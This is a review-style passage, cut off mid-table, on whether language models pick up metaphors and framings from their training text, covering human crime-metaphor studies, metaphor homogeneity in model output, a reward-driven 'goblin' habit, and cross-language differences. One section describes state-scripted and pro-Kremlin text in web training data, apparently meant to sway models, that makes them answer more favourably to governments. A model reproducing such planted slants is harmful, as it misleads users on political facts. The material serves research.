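# Metaphors and framings that language models learn from text, and their effect on how models reason

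## What conceptual metaphors and framings are, and how text could pass them to a model

Large language models learn to produce text by training on very large collections of human writing, which is full of metaphor. Newspapers report crime waves, presidents declare war on drugs, and economists argue over how to jump-start a recovery. *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011) cites an estimate that English speakers produce a new metaphor about every 25 words.

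A model that learns to predict such text has to learn to continue its metaphors. It is less clear whether the model learns only the phrases or also the way of thinking that goes with them, which it could then apply to problems that don't appear in the training text. Linguists and psychologists asked much the same question about people decades earlier. Researchers who study models now take most of their terms from that earlier work's theory, and several test designs and some warnings from its experiments.

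### Conceptual metaphor

In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that people understand abstract subjects by borrowing the structure of more concrete ones, and that everyday phrases reflect this. *SCIENCE IS EXPLORATION* (Hicke and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2024), a study of metaphor and language models, illustrates the idea with the metaphor "life is a journey". A speaker can say "we have come a long way" or "she's at a crossroads" without mentioning life or journeys, and listeners understand easily. A conceptual metaphor is the systematic correspondence behind such a family of phrases. In this example, the journey is the source domain, the familiar subject that provides the structure, and life is the target domain, the subject understood through it.

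Crime is a fuller example because English has two competing metaphors for it. People say that criminals prey on victims and that the police hunt criminals down, as if crime were a wild beast. They also say that crime infects neighbourhoods and plagues cities, as if it were a virus. The same parts of the problem correspond to different things in each metaphor.

| Part of the crime problem | If crime is a beast | If crime is a virus |
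|---|---|---|
| The offender | A predator | A carrier of the infection |
| The residents | Prey | People at risk of catching it and passing it on |
| The police | Hunters | One of several services that contain an outbreak |
| Poverty and poor schools | No obvious counterpart | Conditions in which the infection spreads |
| The literal remedy | Track the animal, then cage or kill it | Find the source, prevent spread, vaccinate |
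| The policy this suggests | More patrols, arrests and prison | Study of root causes, jobs, education |

The last row holds the entailments, which are conclusions about crime that follow only for someone who takes the metaphor seriously. To find out which remedies each metaphor implies, Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked 28 people what a city should do about a literal virus or a literal wild beast. Everyone who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading, and everyone who imagined the beast wanted to capture it and then kill or cage it.

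Some real policies seem to follow from metaphors in this way. An epidemiologist in Chicago based a crime-prevention programme on the regimen doctors use against AIDS and tuberculosis, aiming to stop crime spreading from person to person. Thibodeau and Boroditsky also retell a case from the criminologist George Kelling, in which a serial rapist attacked 11 girls over 15 months while the police kept what they knew secret to trap him. Kelling blamed the metaphor of the hunt, which gave the police no reason to warn the community.

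The source domain alone does not determine a metaphor's entailments. *Not all ANIMALs are equal* (Otmakhova, Guida and Frermann, 2026) compares two ways of describing immigration as water. A "flood" fills a space and somebody has to stop it, while a "tide" is a natural feature of the landscape and may even raise all boats. Describing crime as a virus can also have different entailments, since people talk of fighting infections, and a reader who thinks of a fight may well call for more police.

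The theory's original support also has a gap, because phrases show how people talk, but it takes an experiment to show that they think the same way. Critics of Lakoff and Johnson have argued this for years. The criticism applies at least as strongly to language models, whose output consists of phrases.

### Analogy, framing and conceptual vocabulary

An analogy is a comparison that someone works through by matching the relations in one domain to those in another. Metaphors may begin as analogies. Thibodeau and Boroditsky adopt an account by the psychologists Brian Bowdle and Dedre Gentner, in which a person who first hears crime described as a beast looks for similarities and applies inferences about beasts to crime. After many such encounters, the person has a stored structure for thinking about crime and no longer needs to work out the comparison. On this account, repeated exposure to language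 can build the structure, and a model would also need to build it that way.

Framing is a broader term than conceptual metaphor. *The landslide’s conceptualizing economic decline and its framing effect* quotes the standard definition, by the political scientist Robert Entman. By this definition, framing a subject means selecting some aspects of it and making them salient, and so promoting a certain diagnosis, judgement or remedy. A frame also leaves things out. Describing the COVID-19 pandemic as a war emphasizes danger and urgency but omits the recovery phase and the search for the source.

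Text can frame a fact without using a metaphor. "About 20% of people lack adequate access to healthcare" and "about 80% have it" are two framings of the same fact. In one experiment covered by the scoping review *Framing social policy preferences*, both versions had almost no effect on opinion. A label can also be a framing. Republicans in the United States were much more likely to support a carbon-reduction charge when it was called an "offset" than when it was called a "tax". Below, "framing" covers metaphors, analogies and labels.

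A conceptual vocabulary is the stock of concepts that a body of text provides for describing a subject. A framing is a choice among the descriptions that this vocabulary makes possible, so the vocabulary limits which framings a writer can use. For example, nobody in a language community without computers can describe the mind as a computer.

### The crime experiments

Thibodeau and Boroditsky ran the best-known test of whether metaphors change people's reasoning, and researchers have since used its design to test language models. In the first of five experiments, 485 students read a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and lurking in every neighbourhood, and the other half read that it was a virus infecting the city and plaguing every neighbourhood. Both versions gave the same statistics. The students then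 wrote what Addison should do. Two coders who did not know which version each student had read sorted the answers into enforcement (police, prisons, harsher penalties) or reform (root causes, the economy, education).

Of those who read about a beast, 74% proposed enforcement, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. Most students named the statistics as the part of the report that had influenced them, and only 15 named the metaphor.

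The second experiment changed only one word in the opening sentence, "beast" or "virus". The gap stayed about as large, with 71% of the "beast" group favoring enforcement against 54% of the "virus" group. The third experiment tested whether the word "beast" has this effect merely by bringing hunting and cages to mind. Participants supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read the report with no metaphor in it. The shares favoring enforcement were 64% and 65%, so the word alone made almost no difference. This control is important for language models because they are very good at word association.

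The last two experiments tested whether the metaphor's position in the report mattered, and used a different task. Participants chose one of four issues to investigate further: schools, the economy, the police or the prisons. When the metaphor was in the first sentence, 40% of the beast group chose police or prisons, against 22% of the virus group. When the same sentence came at the end, the figures were 31% and 36%, a difference well within chance. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor has to come before the facts because it works by shaping how people read them. For example, the report's statement that the city's "defense systems have weakened" means something different to a reader with a virus in mind than to one with a beast in mind. The explanation is attractive, but it rests on a comparison between two modest samples, and participants in these experiments chose what to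 investigate rather than proposing policies.

A follow-up study, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013), gave participants a list of policies and asked which was best. Across three experiments with 939 people, 42% of those who read the beast metaphor chose an enforcement policy, compared with 31% of those who read the virus metaphor. People who could not recall the metaphor a few moments later chose a policy that matched it as often as those who could.

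### The dispute over replication

*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) reports four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States. Participants ranked policies, as in the 2013 study, instead of giving free answers, as in 2011. The researchers added versions of the text that called crime simply a "problem" and versions that left out the supporting phrases about weakened defences. In the first two experiments, they also had participants rank the policies before reading as well as after.

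None of the four experiments found an effect of the metaphor. The first three had between 252 and 259 participants each, too few to detect a small effect, so the fourth had 1,026. It scored people's policy rankings from 0 (two reform policies at the top) to 2 (two enforcement policies at the top). The average was 1.05 when crime was called a beast, 1.09 when it was called a virus and 1.10 when it was just called a problem. Reading about crime at all did move people toward enforcement. In the Dutch experiment, the average rose from 1.16 before reading to 1.44 after, whichever version people had read.

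Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that opinion had changed since the earlier study. Raters in that study had placed one of the five policies, developing neighbourhood watch programmes and community outreach, slightly on the enforcement side, at 59 on a 100-point scale. New raters in 2014 placed it at 37, on the reform side, and matched it to the virus more often than to the beast. Thibodeau and Boroditsky pooled a new sample with the comparable part of the fourth experiment by Steen and colleagues and recoded the policy as reform. Enforcement policies then made up 34.0% of choices under the beast metaphor and 29.6% under the virus metaphor. Under the old coding, the same data had shown an effect in the opposite direction.

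A result that changes sign when one answer is recoded is fragile, even if separate raters justify the new coding. The stronger evidence in the reply is a new experiment that left out the ambiguous policy. It asked 521 people to choose between more street patrols and better schools, and 61.0% of the beast group chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of the virus group. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.039) and less than half the size of the gap in 2011.

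The reply also argued against the idea of a neutral control. Readers rated "crime is a problem" as describing a milder situation than either metaphor did, and as a far more ordinary phrase. Replacing a metaphor with a plain word changes several properties of the sentence at once, so comparing the two versions cannot isolate the metaphor's effect. Comparisons between metaphorical and "literal" prompts have the same problem.

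Later work has not changed this conclusion much. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, returned to open-ended answers with 115 German speakers. They found the expected effect with a one-tailed test after excluding the quarter of answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally. When they counted those answers as the original study had, the effect was no longer significant. *Communicating telecom fraud risk in anti-telefraud messages* described loan fraud as an enemy, a virus or an issue and found no effect on support for policy. The only difference it reports is that people who had never encountered such fraud judged it more severe when it was described as an enemy than as an issue.

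A one-word metaphor probably shifts people's views on crime by roughly five to ten percentage points, though not under all conditions. Party loyalty has a larger effect. In the 2015 samples, Republicans were 10 to 20 points more likely than other participants to choose enforcement. Steen and colleagues suggest that the metaphor's effect may vary partly because people may rely on a metaphor only when they need it to understand the subject, and most people already have an idea of crime. If that is right, framings should matter most on unfamiliar problems. Policy questions are a poor test of this because they have no agreed answers.

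### Electricity as water and as a crowd

Questions about electric circuits have agreed answers. Dedre Gentner and Donald Gentner used such questions in *Flowing Waters and Teeming Crowds* (1983), a study of people with little training in physics. Some people picture current as water moving through pipes, while others picture a crowd of small objects or animals moving along a passage. Gentner and Gentner asked about simple circuits with two batteries or two resistors (parts that hold back current), connected either in series (one after the other) or in parallel (side by side).

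Picturing electricity as flowing water makes problems about batteries easy, and picturing it as a moving crowd makes problems about resistors easy. In the water picture, a battery is like a raised tank. Stacking two tanks doubles the pressure, while placing them side by side leaves it unchanged, and the voltage of two batteries follows the same pattern. In the crowd picture, a resistor is like a narrow gate. Two gates in a row slow the crowd more than one does, but two gates side by side let more of it through, which is correct for resistors in parallel. People who think of water tend to see a resistor as an obstruction and conclude that two must always hold back more than one. The crowd picture is less useful for batteries because nothing in it behaves much like one.

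The results followed this pattern, with people who had the water picture doing better on batteries and people who had the crowd picture doing better on parallel resistors. Thibodeau and Boroditsky cite the study as earlier evidence that a metaphor can alter reasoning. For questions about models, this kind of study is more useful than the crime experiments because researchers can predict which mistakes each metaphor should cause. A pattern of right and wrong answers that follows the structure of the metaphor has far fewer possible explanations than an overall shift in opinion. People who already hold different pictures of electricity may also differ in other ways, so the cleanest version of the test assigns the picture at random.

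### How training could pass a mapping to a model

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the larger, the model reads text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, the next token, which is a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. Formally, it reduces the sum over all positions *t* of −log *p*(*w*ₜ | *w*₁ … *w*ₜ₋₁), where *w*ₜ is the word that came next. Nobody tells the model what a metaphor is, and it learns about metaphors only so far as they help it predict the next word.

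Metaphors help a model predict text. If a newspaper column opens by claiming that crime is a virus infecting the city, words such as "spread", "outbreak" and "prevention" become more likely later on, and so do proposals about schools and jobs. A model that learns this connection predicts the column better than one that doesn't. The model could learn it in at least three ways, which would look alike on ordinary text.

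Text could pass a metaphor to a model in three ways. The model could learn an association between words. "Virus" often appears near "spread", so the model raises the probability of "spread" when it reads "virus". The model could also learn to guess what the writer believes. People who call crime a disease may be more likely to favour social programmes, and a model could learn that correlation without connecting crime and disease more deeply. Finally, the model could learn a mapping between the two subjects and reuse what it has learned about contagion when the subject is crime, with offenders in the place of carriers and poverty in the place of bad sanitation.

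A model with limited capacity may learn a mapping between crime and disease, because English has many phrases that treat crime as a disease and one correspondence covers them all, even those too rare to memorise. But the training objective does not require the model to learn it. Hicke and Kristensen-McLachlan make a related point about word meanings. To recognise a metaphor, a reader has to see that a word has a more basic sense than the one in use. The basic sense is usually more concrete or bodily, and it is often not the most common. Next-word prediction does not guarantee that a model will learn to distinguish the two senses.

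A model also learns from writers who disagree. Some describe crime as a beast and others as a virus, so pretraining is unlikely to give the model a single view of crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reached a similar conclusion about people, who seem to hold partly inconsistent representations and switch between them depending on context. A model's context is its prompt, and a metaphor there may lead the model to use one of several ways of reasoning it had already learned.

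In post-training, the next stage, developers train the model further on example conversations, then reward it for answers preferred by human raters or by other models acting as raters. This turns a model that continues documents into an assistant that answers questions. Post-training could strengthen a framing if raters prefer answers that reuse the user's words, because the model would learn to keep using the user's metaphor. It could also suppress a framing. For example, a model rewarded for balanced answers on policy may list both patrols and schools whether the prompt describes crime as a beast or a virus.

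Post-training can suppress a framing in a model's output while leaving intact much of what the model learned in pretraining. The framing might then return in a longer piece of work or on a subject the raters never covered. It therefore helps to test a pretrained model alongside the assistant that developers made from it. A framing that only the assistant shows probably came from post-training.

### Three claims, and what would support each

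The claim that language models have absorbed our metaphors can mean that a model repeats a framing, represents it internally, or reaches different conclusions because of it, and each of these needs different evidence.

A researcher can show that a model repeats a framing by counting how often it appears in the model's answers, then comparing that rate with the rate in human writing on the same subject or with the rate for rival framings. The prompt must not supply the framing, or the count will measure copying from the prompt. Even good evidence of repetition proves little about how the model thinks, because people write "crime wave" without thinking of water, and a model may do the same.

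The claim about internal representation is about the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each word as it reads. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier, to recover information from those numbers. If a probe can distinguish passages that describe crime as a beast from passages that describe it as a virus, that is weak evidence, because the probe may only be detecting the word "virus". The evidence would be stronger if a probe trained on literal epidemics also responded to passages that treat crime as contagious without using disease vocabulary, and if it identified offenders as carriers and poverty as a condition of spread. Even then, the model might not use the information. The most convincing test is to alter the activations directly and see whether the model's later words change as expected from the metaphor.

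Asking a model to explain a metaphor also provides some evidence about this claim, but less than it seems to, because a good answer may repeat an explanation from the training text. Published text contains many explanations of common metaphors, and the Addison report has been in print since 2011.

Testing the claim about conclusions requires an experiment that keeps the facts fixed, varies the framing at random and compares what the model concludes. Problems in the human studies show that the experiment also needs a control for the effect of the word alone and a coding of answers that independent raters have checked, and that it should not rely too heavily on a supposedly neutral version. Questions with correct answers are better than matters of opinion. The size of the effect deserves more attention than its statistical significance, since a researcher can make a trivial difference significant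 by putting the same question to a model thousands of times. The model's own account of its reasons is weak evidence. The students in the first crime experiment said the statistics had influenced them, although the statistics were identical in both versions.

Success on one of these tests does not imply success on another. In 2013 Thibodeau and Boroditsky told 226 people that one city official called crime a beast and another called it a virus, and asked which policy each official probably supported. Participants chose an enforcement policy for the official who said "beast" 87% of the time and for the one who said "virus" 40% of the time. When other people read just one of the metaphors and chose a policy for themselves, the gap was 11 points instead of 47. People recognized what a metaphor implied far more readily than they acted on it. A model might show the same difference, or it might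 do the reverse and follow a framing that it never writes down and cannot explain.

The claim about conclusions also has two versions, depending on where the framing comes from. The first is that readers follow a framing in the text they have just read. A crime experiment tests only this version, because it puts the metaphor into that text. The second is that a model brings a framing to a neutral question because that framing was common in its training text. To test this, researchers have to change the training text and keep everything else about the model the same, which costs far more than writing a new prompt.

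## The metaphors and outlooks models show in ordinary use

The simplest way to study metaphors in language models is to give existing models ordinary requests and read their answers. The answers are evidence mainly of whether models repeat a framing, and much less of whether they represent it internally or reason with it. The origin of a framing also remains uncertain, because pretraining text, post-training and the prompt all contribute to every answer.

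### One dominant metaphor for time

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked each of 25 language models 50 times to write a metaphor about time, which gave 1,250 answers. A model picks each word at random from a set of likely candidates, and the researchers chose settings that allowed plenty of variety. A temperature of 1.0 left the model's probabilities unchanged, and a top-p of 0.9 limited each choice to the most likely words that together hold 90% of the probability.

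To compare the answers, they turned each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the embeddings varied most, and plotted the answers along the top two. The plot had two prominent clusters. Answers in the larger one compared time to a river, and those in the smaller one compared it to a weaver.

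The metaphor for time is one example from a wider study of 100 open-ended requests, drawn from real conversations with a chatbot. Each model answered each request 50 times. For 79% of the pairs of model and request, the 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means that two answers' embeddings point in the same direction. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average. When asked to advertise a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching".

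A later re-analysis confirms that models favour one metaphor for time, but it does not confirm that they divide between two. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected 750 new answers from 15 models and found that a two-dimensional drawing captures only 25% to 41% of the variation among answers to such requests. A drawing that discards most of the variation can make many groups look like two, so they had a language model, Claude Fable 5, read each answer and record what it compared time to. They did the same with 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues shared, which came from 43 open-weight models (models anyone can download) rather than the 25 models in the drawing.

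| What the answer compares time to | 750 new answers, 15 models | 2,150 original answers, 43 models |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| A weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The columns need not add up to 100% because some answers offer several metaphors and others use rarer ones. In the new collection, the sculptor metaphor (18.4%) was more common than the weaver metaphor.

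Schaeffer and colleagues measure the spread of metaphors with an effective number, exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the share of metaphor *i*. This is the number of equally common metaphors that would give the same spread. It was 6.23 for the new answers, but 132 of those answers, mostly from five of the models, offered several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, the effective number was only 1.86 and the river's share was 85.1%. Jiang and colleagues were right that the answers are concentrated, though they misdescribed the pattern.

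Jiang and colleagues' similarity scores need more caution. Their reference point was the similarity between answers to different requests, about 0.11, and any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs already had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found 61.2% of pairs above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Models do repeat themselves, then, but the share of pairs above 0.8 is two to three times the new reference level. The example of time also favours a finding of repetition, because time produced some of the least varied answers among the 12 topics in the re-analysis, which included love, food and the Internet.

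Neither study shows whether models compare time to a river more often than people do. The comparison goes back at least to Heraclitus, and Lakoff and Johnson counted time as motion among the basic conceptual metaphors, so a model that reproduced human writing faithfully would also use it often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Without a reliable human sample, an 80% share could reflect either the habits of English writers or a narrowing during training.

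Training may narrow the range of a model's output. Schaeffer and colleagues cite work by Kirk and others showing that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes output less diverse than supervised fine-tuning does. Jiang and colleagues do not settle on a cause, but their candidates include pretraining data, post-training, memorization and contamination.

The river is models' default metaphor, but they can use others. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request, for example by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Under the strongest rewordings, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea for a topic fell from 48% to about 35%. This probably overstates how much the ideas changed, since the share of answers that the labelling model could not classify roughly doubled and the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise.

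Asking a model for a metaphor also shows only what it writes on request, not whether it uses the river metaphor when it plans a project or explains a delay.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

In one case a developer could trace where a model's metaphors came from because it had access to the training records. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI found this while checking for verbal habits after users had complained that the model was too familiar. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the two words to be included in the check.

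The rise was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that the mentions were concentrated in responses using "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message) described a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin".

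Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions. They therefore had about 26.7 times the average number of mentions per response (66.7 ÷ 2.5), while all other responses had about 0.34 times the average (33.3 ÷ 97.5). This means Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

Some of that difference must come from the instructions, because a request for playful language makes mentions of playful creatures more likely. People who choose a nerdy assistant may also ask more about fantasy games. OpenAI looked for a cause in its reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards some answers more than others. Codex, the company's coding agent, compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers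 with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. Because the compared answers were to the same task, the result cannot be explained by goblins appearing more often in tasks with higher scores. The 76.2% figure does not measure how much higher those answers scored.

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions of goblins also became more common without them. During training, mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. In an invented example, if mentions doubled from 78 to 156 per 10,000 Nerdy answers, they would also double from about 1 to 2 per 10,000 other answers. The Nerdy rate would still be about 78 times higher, so mentions could remain concentrated in Nerdy answers even as the habit spread to others.

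OpenAI explains the spread of goblins as a feedback loop. Training rewarded a playful style, and some of the highly rewarded answers happened to mention goblins. The model then mentioned goblins more often in its practice answers during training. Some of its answers were added to the data for supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate examples, and this made goblins more frequent still. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins. The model had also developed a habit of mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most of its mentions of frogs were legitimate.

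The later history fits this explanation. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. GPT-5.5 never offered Nerdy to users but mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, so the company had to add an instruction to Codex to reduce the mentions. OpenAI does not report training a second copy of a model without the reward, which would have been a more direct test, and outsiders cannot check its internal figures.

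The goblin example shows that a metaphor can be frequent in a model's output without having been frequent in its pretraining text. Pretraining only had to supply the word and some playful uses of it, and a small preference in the reward could then make it common. The river metaphor's frequency in output doesn't prove that it was frequent in pretraining text either, although its long history of human use makes an origin in pretraining more plausible. Training on model-written text could also carry a habit from one company's models to another's, and Jiang and colleagues suggest such contamination as one possible reason why different models sound alike.

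The goblin word counts are only weak evidence about how models think, because OpenAI did not examine whether a model that calls a software fault a gremlin looks for the fault differently.

### Reasoning style in Chinese and English

Comparing the same model's answers in two languages shows more about how source text influences models. Chinese and English writing come from largely different authors, who may explain behaviour or describe families in different ways. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, tested whether models reproduce two such differences that psychologists have described in people. People with an interdependent social orientation put relationships and the group first, while those with an independent one put the individual first. People with a holistic cognitive style explain events by their context and expect things to change, while those with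 an analytic style look to the properties of individual things and to formal logic. These outlooks are broader than any one metaphor, but they work much like framings.

*A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study that compared responses in English and Chinese from GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. The researchers ran each measure 100 times in each language and reset the model between runs. In one task, the models read short accounts of people's behaviour and rated how far personality or circumstances had caused it. They gave more weight to circumstances in Chinese and more to personality in English. Another task asked them to judge an argument that is logically valid but absurd: all things made of plants are healthy, cigarettes are made of plants, therefore cigarettes are healthy. The models were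 more likely to accept the logic in English and to reject the conclusion in Chinese. They also gave higher probabilities in Chinese that two kindergarten children who fight would become lovers as adults.

The difference also appeared in practical advice. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* describes a test in which GPT chose between two insurance slogans, leaning toward the one about "your family's future" in Chinese and the one about "your future" in English. This comes closer than the goblins do to showing an effect on conclusions, because the options were the same in both languages but GPT's recommendation changed.

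Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, dispute that such differences are a general property of language models. They point out that the original study used only two models and very few questions per task: 12 stories about behaviour, four logical arguments and four questions about change. Running each of the four arguments 100 times measures precisely how a model responds to those arguments, but gives little information about how it would respond to others.

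Sun and Wang wrote 30 to 60 items for each of four experiments and gave them to eight newer models, including later versions of GPT and ERNIE. Prompt language had no overall effect in any experiment. A few models, including GPT on two tasks, responded differently depending on the language, but no model did so consistently, and none did so on the logical arguments.

These experiments differ from the original in several ways that could hide an effect. Lu and colleagues had not released their test items, so Sun and Wang wrote new ones. They asked the models to justify every answer, which may make the responses more deliberate. Their logic task asked whether a conclusion was intuitively acceptable, while the original set intuition against formal validity. In the experiment on explaining behaviour, they told the models to respond as an "average Chinese person". Lu and colleagues had found that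 such an instruction makes English answers resemble Chinese ones, so it could remove the difference being tested. But Sun and Wang report that prompts without a role gave much the same results, which makes this less of a concern.

Lu and colleagues probably found a real difference in two models on a small set of questions. Most of the newer models don't show it, which suggests that the difference depends on the model and the wording, and that a model doesn't necessarily reason holistically whenever it answers in Chinese.

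### State media in the training text

The evidence on political subjects is stronger because researchers have looked at the training text as well as the models' answers. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced two collections of news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users the political thought of Xi Jinping.

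They began by searching CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Of its roughly 189 million Chinese documents, 3.1 million (1.64%) shared long stretches of wording with the state articles, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the name, while documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. People and other websites had copied the rest, so a developer who excluded government and news sites would still include most of this text.

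Companies do not publish the training data of their commercial models, but the text a model has memorized can reveal some of it. Waight and colleagues picked 20-word phrases typical of the state articles, gave several GPT and Claude models the first ten words and checked whether they supplied the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, which was at least as high as the rate for common phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages.

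This text need not have been written to influence models, though some propaganda apparently is. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found material from the Pravda network in Common Crawl. The network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda, and DFRLab judges that it is almost certainly meant to influence language models.

Finding text in a dataset does not show that it affected the model, so Waight and colleagues ran a training test on Llama 2 13b, an open-weight model that had been trained on relatively little Chinese text. They continued pretraining copies of it, each on one of three sets of Chinese text: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates, or a random sample of other Chinese web pages. They then gave every copy the same standard post-training in English. Finally, they asked each copy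 144 questions in Chinese about China and compared its answers with the original model's.

After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's new answer was more favourable to the government than its old one almost 80% of the time, compared with about half the time if the training had made no difference. The other two bodies of text had a smaller effect in the same direction. The comparison with unscripted news is the most informative, because both sets of articles were written under state control and covered similar events, so they differed largely in how they described them.

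After training on 64,000 documents, copies of the model differed in how they answered the question "Is China an autocracy?" The copy trained on random web pages called China an autocratic country, as the original model had. The copy trained on unscripted news denied this and described a hybrid political system. The copy trained on scripted news also denied it, and said that China's socialist system is a form of democracy. That last answer adopts the state's concept of democracy, which is compatible with one-party rule. This is only one example, though, and the study mainly measured how favourable answers were, which can also change when a model omits a fact or gets one wrong.

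Audits of commercial models fit the same pattern. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 political questions in Chinese and in English, translated the answers into one language and gave the unlabelled pairs to nine research assistants. For questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, they picked it about half the time, so the Chinese answers were not more positive in general.

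With a language model as the judge, the figure was 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The pattern also held for questions from real users about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. These models are now old, but Waight and colleagues report similar results from the audit and the memory test with the newest models available at publication.

### Whether the prompt language only signals an audience

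Another explanation could account for the differences in all the comparisons between languages. A question in Chinese usually comes from a Chinese reader, and a model may have learned to infer its audience from the language and give those readers what they expect. If so, the differences would not be evidence of how the model itself reasons.

Some of Lu and colleagues' evidence supports this reading. When they told a model in English that it was an average person born and living in China, its answers became more holistic and interdependent, much like those it gave in Chinese. The model could evidently produce either style in English, and a short cue was enough to switch it. But the cue told the model what role to play, not who its reader was. A better test would vary the language and the stated reader separately, for instance by asking the question in Chinese and describing the user as an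 American who is studying the language.

Language can also affect people's outlook, at least, when the audience stays the same. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* cites research in which Chinese-English bilinguals showed more positive attitudes toward mental health issues after reading a scenario in English than after reading it in Chinese.

Waight and colleagues have evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that models flatter the reader's country. They compared answers in English with answers in the local language for 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. Answers in the local language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free. In the countries with the freest press, they were about the same as the English answers or slightly less favourable. If models were only flattering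 readers, they should favour Norway's government when prompted in Norwegian, just as they favour Turkmenistan's when prompted in Turkmen.

This doesn't rule out a subtler version, in which a model has learned that readers in some countries expect praise of the government and readers in others expect criticism. The comparison is also correlational, and countries with little press freedom differ from the rest in other ways. For example, developers may have done less post-training in their languages.

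The training test on Llama 2 is harder to explain as the model tailoring its answers to readers. Every copy of the model answered the same questions in the same language, and the answers changed with the extra training text. Training on scripted news in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, also made answers in other languages more favourable to Beijing. The effect was largest in traditional Chinese, then Japanese, then Korean, matching the order of how many tokens each shares with simplified Chinese. Tailoring to readers would be unlikely to make answers in Japanese more favourable to Beijing, so the overlap in written symbols explains the pattern better.

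The objection therefore doesn't fully explain the political answers. It could still explain the reasoning styles, because nobody has run a matching experiment that trains copies of a model on holistic and analytic writing. Even if it does, the model must have learned from text what Chinese readers expect, and it remains unclear whether the model also relies on that outlook when no reader seems to want it. The Llama 2 test is also a limited comparison of sources, because the model had been trained on a vast amount of English before its first scripted article, whereas historical language models are trained only on text from their chosen period.

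## Tests of comprehension and probes of internal representations

To test whether a model has learned the mapping behind a metaphor or only its usual wording, researchers ask questions that the wording alone does not answer, or examine and alter the model's activations.

### Inferences from everyday metaphors

Comșa, Eisenschlos and Narayanan (2022) built *MiQA*, an early comprehension test, from a list of 100 basic metaphors that children learn young, such as "understanding is seeing". They wrote 150 sets of four sentences. Each set has a metaphorical sentence, a literal sentence from the same source domain, and one conclusion that follows from each of the two. For example, "I see what you mean" implies "I understand you", while "I see what you are pointing at" implies "My eyes are working well".

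The sets produce 300 questions. Half give the metaphor and ask which conclusion follows, and half give the literal conclusion and ask which sentence implies it. The wrong option is always tempting to a reader who confuses the literal and metaphorical senses. Given "A plan is not solid", the model must choose "We should not follow it" over "A hammer could break it".

| | Choosing the conclusion, no examples | Choosing the conclusion, five examples | Choosing the premise, no examples | Choosing the premise, five examples |
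|---|---|---|---|---|
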